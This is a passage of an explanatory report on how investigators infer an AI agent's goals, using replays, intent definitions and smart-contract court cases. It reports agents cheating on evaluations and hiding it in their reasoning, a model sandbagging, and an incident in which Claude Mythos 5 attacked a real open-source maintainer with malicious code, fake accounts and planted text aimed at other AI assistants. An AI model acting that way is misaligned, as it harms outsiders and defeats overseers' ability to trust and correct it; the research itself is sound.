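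It can be impossible to tell gaming from honest error in a single run. In another setting built by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, a customer service agent has to end each conversation with a link where the customer can rate it. An agent seeking good ratings might leave the link out when the customer is angry. But one missing link could equally be a mistake, so the researchers compared how often agents omitted it for angry and for friendly customers. OpenAI likewise notes that honest mistakes can be hard to distinguish from subtle strategic misbehaviour when only an agent's actions are monitored.

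A model's written reasoning occasionally settles whether it knowingly cheated. During a protein-design test in CheatBench, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's submission and opened the file in its next step. Such clear evidence is unusual. The company's interface withheld the models' reasoning from Ghosh's study, and the models trained under prohibitions often hid or disguised their cheating in their written reasoning. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes combining several kinds of evidence: what the model seemed to believe, what alternatives it had, what it wrote in its reasoning, and how its behaviour changed in similar runs. A record of the original task could provide the first three, but the last requires replay tests.

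Gaming can also look like drift. If an agent works honestly until it gets stuck and then takes a shortcut, its log will show it complying at first and then departing from its goal. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, models that kept a memory from one game to the next tended to keep cheating once they had started, which would look like drift across the series. But cheating does not always follow failed attempts. In Ghosh's study, 16 of the 55 cheats came before the agent had run any tests, and runs of failed tests were no more common before a cheat than expected by chance.

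Asking the agent afterwards gives mixed results. In all 55 of Ghosh's cases of cheating, the agent named the shortcut when a final message asked it for a report to the user. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus had mentioned none of their 52. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations. AISI also questioned models about their conduct, and according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. The two results are compatible, because an agent can describe a shortcut accurately and still treat it as permitted. Requesting a final report takes little effort and is worth doing, but the investigator should use the answer as evidence of what the agent did and check the instruction for what it was allowed to do.

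## How to test whether an agent pursued the goal on record

Suppose the goal record for Maria Okafor's office agent is complete and unaltered. It shows that she asked the agent to keep printer paper in stock for at most $400 a month, but not that the agent was trying to do so when it placed an order. An agent with a different goal might have placed the same order, so investigators have to infer the goal Okafor's agent pursued from how it behaves.

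### Why one choice fits many goals

Suppose the agent can buy a case of paper from supplier A for $38, delivered tomorrow, or from supplier B for $42, delivered in a week. It chooses A. The table shows each option's score under four possible goals, where higher is better.

| Possible goal | Score for A | Score for B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend as little as possible | −38 | −42 | A |
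| Get the paper quickly | −1 | −7 | A |
| Give business to supplier A | 1 | 0 | A |
| No preference | 0 | 0 | Either |

The order is consistent with all four rows. Ng and Russell (2000) proved the general result in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a paper on working backwards from behaviour to a reward function. An agent's behaviour is optimal for a reward function exactly when, in every situation s and for every alternative action a,

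Q(s, a*) ≥ Q(s, a)

where a* is the action the agent takes in that situation. Q is the total reward to expect from taking an action and then behaving as observed. Many reward functions meet this condition. One that gives zero for everything always does, because both sides are then zero. Ng and Russell suggested preferring reward functions that make the observed actions better than the alternatives by a wide margin. That rule helps to select an answer, but it is no evidence that the agent pursued the goal selected.

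The problem is worse if the agent makes mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that any behaviour fits any reward function if the observer assumes nothing about how well the agent plans. For example, an agent that wanted the slowest delivery but chose suppliers badly could also have picked supplier A.

Ten more orders at the same prices would not narrow the list. But if A raised its price to $45, an agent trying to save money would switch to B, while one trying to get fast delivery would stay with A. An investigator can create that situation in a test.

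### Replaying a task with one instruction changed

In a counterfactual replay, an investigator restores the logged state from just before an action, changes one thing and lets the agent continue. A model's output varies from run to run, so the investigator repeats the replay many times with and without the change and compares how often the agent takes the action.

In an invented case, the office agent buys paper in May from an unapproved supplier, although its system prompt allows only approved ones. The day before, Okafor had added the sentence "We must not run out this week." To find out whether that sentence led the agent to break the rule, the firm's engineers run the task 20 times with the sentence and 20 times without it.

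| Version | Bought from an unapproved supplier | Did not | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the sentence | 14 | 6 | 70% |
| Without it | 3 | 17 | 15% |

If the sentence had no effect, a gap of 55 percentage points between the rates would occur by chance about once in 1,000 such experiments. But with so few runs, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 80 points.

Judging by these rates, the sentence Okafor added probably also caused the violation in the original May order, though nobody can be sure about a single order. The agent broke the rule in 3 of 20 runs without the sentence, so about 3 of the 14 violations with it might have happened anyway. The sentence made the difference in the other 11, or 79% of the 14. The agent still broke a rule that was in force, whatever Okafor had added.

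The engineers should decide before they start what counts as a violation, and whoever classifies the runs should not know which version each one used. A third set of runs, with a neutral sentence in place of Okafor's, would show whether any extra text has the same effect. If the agent never breaks the rule in 20 runs of the original version, the log may be missing something, or the behaviour may be uncommon, since a true rate of up to about 14% is compatible with that result.

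The goal record already contains the versions of the model and the agent's software, and their settings, though the provider must also still run that model. For a valid replay, the engineers also need a log of:

- everything in the model's input at that moment, including any summary of earlier work
- the description of each tool and the full text of every result, because a supplier's page may have changed since
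- the date, time and remaining budget as the agent saw them

If the agent does something new during a test, even a perfect log of the original run won't contain the response. For example, if the agent sends a supplier an email that it didn't send originally, somebody has to simulate the supplier's reply, and the agent may behave differently if it notices.

### The July 2026 incident at AISI

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has used replays to investigate an incident from 25 to 28 July 2026, in which agents in its cybersecurity tests acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts at two challenges, according to its technical report, as quoted by Willison. The actions failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm. In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project, created fake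 accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants with planted text.

#### What the agent had been told

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the system prompt. In the prompt, the agent was told that it was taking part in a capture-the-flag competition, where players search target computers for a hidden piece of text, and that it should not give up if its first approach failed. The prompt did not mention real people or any limits on using the internet. According to the agent's summary of the task, the flag was on a web server in one of three connected networks, and the agent's own network, a support network and a logging machine were out of scope.

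AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some safety filters. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that nobody had told the models to avoid the internet. A goal record would therefore have shown which machines to attack and which to leave alone, but it would not have included an explicit ban on attacking third parties.

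During the test, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. This suggests an honest error, and replays can test that explanation. If the agent attacked because it thought the maintainer was simulated, correcting that belief should stop the attack.

#### The replays

Järviniemi and colleagues started from the moment when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They had the software compact the agent's history into a summary, in which they replaced misleading words, such as "personas", with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the agent was on the live internet, that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that the attack would affect real people and that the maintainers were outside the authorised targets. They ran the agent 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications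 to all 16, with simulated tools and up to 50 turns per run.

The clarifications did not lower the attack rate. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs that included all 16 clarifications. The researchers also questioned the model directly, using the same edited summaries. With about four clarifications, it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. A simple factual mistake therefore cannot explain the attack.

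The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which repeated that the maintainers were real and told the agent to leave them alone and undo what it had done to them. The attack continued in 3 of 25 runs. The earlier clarifications had already put the maintainers out of scope, so the direct prohibition probably caused most of the drop, though the prominent heading or the order to undo earlier actions may have contributed. As with the chess prompts, a paraphrase could obscure the difference between the two sets of instructions.

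#### How far the inference goes

These replays tested whether Mythos 5 would continue an attack, not why it had started one. The summary described the attack as already under way and listed the malicious code change among the next steps. The clarifications were in that summary too, whereas people normally put limits in the system prompt or the request. Another model, Claude Opus 5, classified the runs and counted preparing an attack as continuing it. In 9% of runs, Mythos 5 considered whether its tool results were simulated.

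Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion would let it carry on. They think it was most likely trying to complete the assigned task. They also suspect that training had rewarded this kind of reasoning, but they had no access to details of the training. On this account, the agent pursued the goal on record, which was to obtain the flag, in a way that nobody had authorised.

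A larger evaluation tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason stated in its written reasoning when it did not try.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
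| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 might well attack if the obstacles were smaller. Good behaviour can also be consistent with several goals. Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs its reasoning correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated.

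#### Anthropic's assessment

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on the same day as AISI's findings. It covers the nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs that included unsanctioned actions, and examines the attack on the maintainer in most detail. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic considered the behaviour severe, and describes it as overreach and dishonesty. Anthropic and AISI shared transcripts and discussed their findings, so their agreement is not fully independent. METR is also reviewing the incident.

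Both evaluations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. But according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they differ on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they realised they were being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues write that they cannot rule out the second explanation. In the larger evaluation, Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of runs, while newer Anthropic models' reasoning did so much more often. Any replay has this problem, because a model that recognises the test may not behave as it did in the original task.

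In an earlier group of incidents, the instructions contained a false statement. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests by an outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A goal record would have contained that statement, and investigators could have replayed the task without it. The system prompt in AISI's test contained no such statement.

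### When an outcome counts as intended

Investigators may also want to know whether an agent intended a particular result. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that can apply to software. An agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if a different action, once guaranteed to cause the same outcome, would become just as good for the agent.

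In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to collect the money, because he would have had no reason to start the fire if he were going to get it anyway, but he did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still have started the fire for the money if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

The formal version compares the agent's policy π, meaning its rule for choosing actions, with an alternative π̂:

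E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed as π would have caused it]

Here E[U] is the agent's expected utility, a score for how well things turn out by its own standard, and Y is a set of outcomes. If the condition holds for Y but for no smaller set, the agent intended the outcomes in Y. The full definition also limits Y to the circumstances in which the agent's choice made a difference. Using a set allows for mixed motives, such as those of a donor who would not give for either the tax deduction or the good deed alone. Requiring that the condition fail for smaller sets excludes side effects, such as the charity newsletter the donor also receives.

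Nobody can read an agent's utility directly, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural test, in which an investigator fixes the outcome and sees whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that this test agrees with their utility-based definition if the agent always chooses the best policy, whatever the investigator changes, and switches policies only when it gains from switching. Real agents meet these conditions only roughly.

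The test gave a sensible result when someone who thought they were having a heart attack asked GPT-4 whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the message added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 answered the question about aspirin, so getting help had been a reason for its first answer. The test failed when a user asked for a translation of French instructions for making an explosive. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the request added that the user already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text to teach the user to make explosives. More plausibly, the added sentence alerted the model to the danger.

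To test the office agent's order in May, the engineers could add a confirmed delivery for that afternoon from an approved supplier, so that the office would have paper without the agent's purchase. If the agent then didn't buy from the unapproved supplier, keeping paper in stock was a reason for the original purchase. If it still bought the paper, the engineers would have to look for another reason, such as price.

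In the AISI incident, a comparable test would give the agent another way into the target network and see whether it left the maintainer alone. AISI's replays instead changed what the agent was told about the maintainer. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the agent probably intended to compromise the maintainer's project as a means of reaching the flag, while any harm to the maintainer would be a side effect. The definition covers what lawyers call direct intent but not indirect intent, which includes side effects that the actor knew were almost certain. A finding of "not intended" would therefore not clear the agent's developer or deployer.

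Investigators need an accurate model of what causes what in the agent's environment, and they must be able to hold outcomes fixed and run the agent again. An ordinary log records only what the agent did in one set of circumstances. Ward and colleagues concede that checking every smaller set of outcomes is infeasible in practice.

### Searching for an objective nobody disclosed

Replays work best when investigators already suspect a particular instruction. A goal learned in training may not appear in any instruction, so investigators have to search for it.

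In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could find a model's hidden goal. They trained a model to seek high ratings from reward models, the programs that score answers during training, even when this made its answers worse for users. The training documents described invented quirks of reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The model added chocolate to recipes that did not call for it, and also exploited quirks that were described in the documents but that it had not been trained to exploit.

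Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three had its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the data, tested the model's behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into patterns that people can try to interpret. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and did not find the objective. This is some evidence for keeping a record of training as well as instructions, but it is weak because only one team worked without the weights and training data.

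Later work has automated the search. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic reported that an AI investigator identified the same model's hidden objective in 13% of runs, and in 42% when a second agent combined the findings of many investigations. *AuditBench* (2026) is a set of 56 models with planted behaviours that they do not disclose when asked. In tests on these models, tools that worked well on their own often did not help an AI investigator, and results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour.

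AISI also ran an auditing game to test ten ways of detecting sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. The auditors could not reliably tell sandbagging models from honest ones. Retraining a model on a correct example restored the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved honest models too, which led to false accusations. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective, especially since the auditors in these studies knew there might be something to find.

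### The agent's own explanation

The easiest way to find out why an agent acted is to read its written reasoning or ask it afterwards. Several studies have checked these accounts against other evidence.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a method much like a replay. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. An investigator therefore cannot conclude that an instruction had no effect just because the reasoning doesn't mention it.

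A model's explanation after the fact can describe a method it did not use. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the size of the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the school method of carrying the one. The mismatch was not a sign of deception, because a model can learn to explain addition from textbooks without access to its own calculations.

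Mythos 5's explanations were more suspect. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked several models whether the maintainer was real, they found 15 types of invalid argument in the answers, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for Claude in the maintainer's project, though many human programmers use such files. In 17%, it argued that a real competition would never authorise an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer had to be part of the exercise. This argument is circular because it assumes that the competition had authorised the attack.

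The answers also depended on when the question was asked. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 more often answered that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack would help it find the flag. When Opus 5 was asked to assess only the tool results, it judged them to be evidence against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, and evidence for a link in only one. An investigator should therefore record when each question was asked, and ask it on a copy of the agent's saved state so that the question cannot influence the task.

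Reasoning that openly describes a plan to break a rule is strong evidence of intent, because an honest mistake would rarely produce it. An innocent explanation is weaker evidence, since it could come from an honest mistake or a convenient one. Järviniemi and colleagues still found the written reasoning crucial to understanding the incident. In it, the agent claimed that the maintainer was simulated, and they could test that claim in the replays.

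## What smart-contract disputes show about written purpose

Anyone can replay a smart contract exactly, which is rarely possible with an AI agent. A smart contract is a program that carries out an agreement automatically, usually on the shared ledger of a blockchain. For example, a buyer and seller might have a program hold $100 and pay it to the seller if the courier's system reports delivery by Friday, or return it to the buyer if it doesn't. The ledger records the program and, in order, every instruction it receives and every payment it makes.

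Suppose the courier leaves the parcel at the wrong house and marks it as delivered. The program pays the seller. An investigator could prove every step, but couldn't tell from the ledger whether the buyer and seller had agreed to payment when the parcel arrived or when the courier marked it as delivered. The ledger identifies accounts rather than people, but it is otherwise a nearly perfect record of code and actions, so disputes about smart contracts are a good test of what such a record lacks.

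### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum, a blockchain whose currency is ether. In spring 2016, investors paid about 12 million ether, then worth some $150 million, for tokens that let them vote on which projects to fund. A member who disagreed with the others could leave and take a share of the money into a new fund.

The terms on The DAO's website described explanations in ordinary language as "merely offered for educational purposes". Under those terms, the code on the ledger prevailed over any explanation that conflicted with it.

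On 17 June 2016 somebody withdrew about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million, by exploiting the order of the program's steps. When a member left, the program moved the member's share and paid any rewards due before it set the old balance to zero. The payment let the recipient's own program run, and the attacker's program requested the share again before the balance was set to zero. A member with 100 ether who repeated this 30 times would have moved 3,000 ether.

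In an open letter the next day, someone claiming to be the attacker thanked The DAO for the money and objected to the word "theft". Nobody verified who wrote the letter, but it gave a serious argument that the withdrawal was within the agreement, because investors had agreed that the code contained all the terms and the code allowed repeated withdrawals.

On the other side, no investor would have understood the fund to work that way. The programmers' published source code had the comment "Burn DAO Tokens" just above the faulty lines, which is good evidence that they meant the departing member's balance to disappear at that point. But the terms gave authority to the version on the ledger, which was compiled and contained no comments. The clearest written evidence of purpose was therefore outside the text that governed the fund.

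A much older case about a cash machine also counts against the attacker. In *Kennison v Daire* (1986), a man who had closed his bank account but kept his card took $200 from an offline machine that would pay anyone with a card and the right code. The High Court of Australia upheld his conviction for larceny, holding that the bank had not consented to the withdrawal merely by programming the machine in a way that made it possible. The comparison is imperfect because the bank had never told its customers that the machine's behaviour overrode the bank's conditions, whereas The DAO came close to telling investors this in its terms.

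No court decided whether the withdrawal was theft. Instead, on 20 July 2016, most of Ethereum's users adopted altered software that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. A minority kept running the original ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, where the withdrawal still stands.

### The programmer's purpose in *Quoine v B2C2*

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a case about trading software rather than a smart contract, Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counts when programs make a deal with each other.

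Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded automatically. By 19 April 2017, a fault at Quoine had stopped its own program from posting prices, so the market for buying ether with bitcoin was almost empty. That day, Quoine's software calculated that some customers trading with borrowed money no longer had enough collateral, and bought ether on their behalf at the best price available. The only offers left were B2C2's, at about 10 bitcoin per ether, some 250 times the usual rate of about 0.04. B2C2 gained roughly 3,000 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its terms described completed orders as irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

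Quoine argued that the trades were a mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract can fail if one side was fundamentally mistaken about a term and the other side knew it. Nobody on either side was watching when the trades happened, so the court had to decide where to look for that knowledge.

Four of the five judges focused on what B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, knew at any time between writing the software and the trades. They did so because the programs were deterministic and could respond only as they had been programmed to. The judges asked whether Boonen had set the price knowing that only a mistaken buyer would accept it, and whether he had meant to profit from the mistake.

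Boonen had chosen 10 bitcoin as a fallback for when the market had too few orders for his program to calculate a normal price. The trial judge accepted that he meant it to protect B2C2 and had not foreseen trades like these. Because of that finding, the defence of mistake failed. The majority also held that the buyers had made no mistake about the price as a term of the contract, only about whether the platform would work properly. Quoine was liable for breach of contract.

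The majority could not have answered its question from the code alone, because a programmer who hoped to profit from a broken market would have typed the same number in the same place. Boonen explained the number after the dispute had begun, when he had good reason to prefer an innocent explanation. A note written the day he chose it, such as "fallback if the order book is too thin", would have been better evidence.

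Jonathan Mance, who dissented, thought the court should ask what a reasonable trader would have concluded on learning of the trades and their circumstances. Anyone who saw a price 250 times the market rate would have known something had gone badly wrong, so Mance would have let the reversal stand. On this approach, what Boonen had in mind when he wrote the program matters much less.

#### Applying the reasoning to an AI agent

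The majority's test works because Boonen chose the price. Suppose B2C2 had instead told an AI agent to keep offering ether at a profit whatever the market did, and the agent had settled on a price of 10 bitcoin. Suppose also that the model's developer had never thought about ether, the deployer's system prompt covered only general risks, and the trader had not mentioned a price. Even if all three answered truthfully, the court would find nobody who had foreseen the offer. The agent's written reasoning might include "only a buyer in trouble would accept this", but it's unclear whether a court should treat that as B2C2's knowledge.

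Setting the model's temperature to zero would make the agent's choices more repeatable, but the problem would remain because it would not let anyone foresee them. The trial judge had recognised that the law might need to develop differently for AI systems that could be said to have minds of their own.

A goal record would still help a court. B2C2 would fail the majority's test if the record contained an instruction to exploit other traders' technical faults, while an instruction never to charge more than twice the market price would show that the firm had not wanted the trades. If the record contained neither instruction, Mance's test would be easier to apply than the majority's, because his doesn't require anyone to have thought about the price in advance.

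### Mango Markets and the word "borrow"

Two American prosecutions tested written purpose under criminal law, where prosecutors must prove more than an unfair result. The first concerned Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform that ran on smart contracts. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to push up the price of the platform's token, MNGO. He then used his inflated position as collateral to withdraw about $110 million of other users' cryptocurrency. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2023) called this a fraudulent scheme, while Eisenberg called it a legal trading strategy.

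A jury convicted Avraham Eisenberg in 2024, but in May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, acquitted him of wire fraud. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* explains the reasoning. Wire fraud requires a false statement, and prosecutors argued that Eisenberg made one by pressing a button marked "borrow" when he did not intend to repay. Subramanian found that Mango had no terms of service and did not require users to promise repayment. "There was just the word 'borrow,'" he wrote, and the platform could as easily have chosen "access collateral". He also found that Eisenberg had not misstated the value of his collateral, because the platform measured that value itself.

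In their appeal, prosecutors point to Mango's user guide, which stated that borrowers had to pay interest and keep a "Health Ratio above 0%" until they repaid the loan. Mango therefore had a written account of what borrowing involved, but no terms that made the guide either binding or irrelevant. The DAO's terms, by contrast, expressly ranked explanations below the code. A goal record can have the same weakness as Mango's guide if it contains a helpful description but doesn't show who adopted it or whether it takes priority over the limits that software enforces.

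Subramanian also vacated Eisenberg's convictions for commodities fraud and manipulation. Bathgate, Stansfield and Sohail (2025) say he did so because New York was the wrong place for the trial. Their title, *Mango Markets Guilty Conviction Overturned on Appeal*, is mistaken, since the trial judge, not an appeals court, overturned the verdict. They suggest that platforms may need written terms because automatic contracts can leave victims without recourse.

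The decision did not establish that anything the code allows is lawful. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that Subramanian did not consider Mango's code relevant to Eisenberg's trades on other exchanges. Traders there had never agreed to Mango's rules, whether in code or in words.

### The Peraire-Bueno brothers

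In the second prosecution, the defendants had deceived a program, or at least sent it false data. Anton and James Peraire-Bueno ran Ethereum validators, computers that check new blocks of transactions and add them to the ledger. Many validators use MEV-Boost, software that lets specialised companies arrange the transactions in a block. A relay passes each proposed block from the company to the validator, and keeps the contents hidden until the validator has signed a header, which summarises the block. Chowdhary (2026), in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*, describes what the brothers did in April 2023:

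1. They placed eight bait transactions to attract bots that make money by trading just before and after other people's orders.
2. The bots' trades went into a proposed block.
3. The brothers' validator signed a header in which two important fields contained only zeros. The relay didn't check those fields, and released the contents of the block.
4. The brothers replaced some of the transactions with their own and gained about $25 million in roughly 12 seconds.

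Prosecutors had unusually direct evidence of purpose. Their indictment described a planning document that divided the scheme into four stages: the bait, unblinding the block, the search and the propagation. Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025) reports that the jury still could not agree after a highly technical three-week trial and three days of deliberation. The lawyers had disagreed about what the brothers needed to know to be guilty. DL News reported that prosecutors argued the pair could be guilty "even if they didn't know" their actions were illegal.

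On 16 November 2026 Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted the brothers. Wire fraud requires a misrepresentation that matters to the person or system receiving it, and Clarke found that the false fields "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient". The planning document could show what they wanted, but not that the false fields were material, because the relay ignored those fields.

Prosecutors had also tried to rely on the network's purpose. Ethereum's technical specifications include a guide called "Honest Validator" on how validators are expected to behave, and the prosecution put forward an "honest validator" theory of fraud. Coin Center (2025), a cryptocurrency policy group, filed a brief opposing the theory. *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) quotes the group's Peter Van Valkenburgh, who feared that the theory would let the government "impose its own code of conduct on Ethereum validators". Clarke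 accepted that the scheme "may have frustrated the spirit" of MEV-Boost's design, but held that this was not fraud in an environment with "no terms of use".

The judge's ruling was narrow. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, a Reuters report, quotes her as saying that the question was not whether the conduct was "right or moral", or even whether it broke laws the brothers had not been charged under.

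| Case and charges | Jury | Trial judge | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenberg: wire fraud | Guilty, 2024 | Acquitted, May 2025, because he made no false statement to Mango | Prosecutors filed their appeal brief in December 2025 |
| Eisenberg: commodities fraud and manipulation | Guilty, 2024 | Convictions vacated, May 2025, because the trial was in the wrong place | Prosecutors had to decide whether to try him again |
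| Peraire-Bueno brothers: wire fraud and two conspiracy charges | No verdict, November 2025 | Acquitted, November 2026, because they made no material misrepresentation | Case closed, with no retrial |

Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) describes the choice facing prosecutors over the vacated charges. In November 2026, Toon still described Eisenberg's charges as overturned. The government could appeal Eisenberg's acquittal because a win would simply restore the jury's guilty verdict. The brothers' jury never reached a verdict, and prosecutors have been unable to appeal an acquittal in such cases since *United States v. Martin Linen Supply* (1977).

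Clarke's reasoning could lead to the opposite result if somebody lies to an AI agent. The relay ignored the false fields, but a language model processes all the text in its context. If the office agent orders 50 extra reams because a supplier's web page falsely states that Maria Okafor has approved them, the false statement has changed the agent's behaviour. To prove this, prosecutors would need the saved page and, ideally, replays of the task with the sentence removed. They would still have to persuade a court that deceiving the agent counts as deceiving the firm. Prosecutors are already making a similar argument in the Eisenberg appeal, where they compare Mango's algorithm to the programs that banks use to approve loans.

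### Tying the words to the code

The simplest technical remedy, the Ricardian contract, is older than blockchains. Ian Grigg, a programmer who worked on payment systems, devised it in the 1990s. It is a signed document that both people and software can read. Software computes the document's hash, and every later transaction under the contract includes that hash. Anyone holding a transaction can then find the exact prose that applied to it, and nobody can substitute a different version afterwards.

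If The DAO had linked its tokens to a written document by hash, each token could have pointed to a sentence such as "a departing member may take only that member's share, once". The attacker could not have disputed those words. But the hash would not have made the program follow them, so the attacker could still have exploited the flaw in the code. If the document had also stated that the code prevailed in any conflict, the sentence would have made little difference. Payment mandates similarly bind a purchase to signed limits, and their usefulness also depends on how well those limits are written.

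The order of priority therefore matters as much as the binding. The Law Commission of England and Wales addressed both in *Smart legal contracts* (2021), its advice to the UK government. It concluded that existing contract law could handle such contracts without new legislation. The Commission distinguished contracts written in ordinary language and merely performed by code, contracts written entirely in code, and hybrids of the two. It encouraged the parties to a hybrid contract to state which version takes priority.

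The Commission proposed interpreting terms written in code by asking what they would mean to a reasonable person who understands code. Under this test, a program's meaning can differ from what it does when it runs. A competent programmer who read The DAO's source code would probably have concluded that each balance should pay out once, and that the steps were in the wrong order. The Commission also saw value in ordinary-language explanations alongside the code, provided the parties make clear whether those explanations are terms of the contract.

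English courts interpret contracts objectively, so a programmer's private note would carry little weight in deciding what a term meant. A statement of purpose that both sides had seen and accepted would carry far more. Courts can also correct a document that fails to express what the parties agreed, a remedy called rectification, and when deciding whether to do this they do consider earlier drafts and messages.

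This approach does not transfer easily to AI agents, because nobody can read an agent's terms in a language model's weights the way a reasonable programmer can read a smart contract. The words people gave the agent would have to take the place of the code.

The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) deals more directly with systems that surprise their users. UNCITRAL is the United Nations body for international trade law, and its model laws have no force until a country enacts them. This one covers AI systems as well as simpler programs. It lets the parties to a contract agree in advance who an automated system's actions will be attributed to. If they haven't agreed, an action is attributed to whoever uses the system for that purpose.

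A further rule bars the other party from relying on an action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. This rule is closer to Mance's dissent than to the majority's approach in *Quoine*, because it does not depend on what a programmer had in mind.

Suppose the office agent agrees to pay $4,200 for ten cases of paper that the supplier normally sells for $420. Okafor's recorded monthly limit of $400 is good evidence on the first condition, that her firm did not expect such an order. On the second, the supplier should have noticed a price ten times its own. If the agent instead pays the normal $420, the record shows just as clearly that it broke its limit. But the supplier could not have known about a limit that only the firm can see, so the record does not help with the second condition, and the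 firm would probably have to honour the order.

### Should the code alone govern?

The argument for letting code govern is that it gives certainty. Strangers can trade through a smart contract without trusting each other or a court, because both can see in advance what the program will do. They lose some of that certainty if a judge can later decide that the program was meant to do something else. People who have lost money also have a motive to claim a purpose that nobody mentioned before. In the Peraire-Bueno case, a conviction would have punished two people for breaking a rule that the court could not find in any terms of use.

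This argument is strongest against purposes that people invent or infer afterwards. It is much weaker against a purpose that the parties wrote down, dated and accepted beforehand, because nobody has to reconstruct it. Vague wording would still cause trouble. "Members should treat each other fairly" would have raised as many disputes about The DAO as it resolved, but "each member may withdraw only their own share" would have resolved the main one.

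Smart contracts also provide less certainty than they appear to. The DAO's programmers wrote its code and its investors could all read it, but the attacker was the one who profited from understanding it. Most of Ethereum's users found the result intolerable and changed the ledger, despite terms that made the code the final authority. Mango's operators could also pause or change their platform, as prosecutors note, and did so after Eisenberg's trades. In both cases, people judged the code by its purpose only after the money was gone, and they had no agreed statement of that purpose.

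The idea that code alone should govern barely works for AI agents. The software around an agent may permit any purchase, message or deletion that the agent's account allows. If everything the software permitted counted as agreed, the agent that deleted 2,000 files to satisfy a format check would have done nothing wrong, and neither would almost any other agent with valid permissions. Enforceable limits such as a maximum price can still determine whether a payment goes through. In a dispute over whether it should have gone through, the people involved also need the instruction, and anyone who wants to hold an outsider to that instruction must have shown it to the outsider first.

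## What the law requires to be recorded and how the record serves a claim

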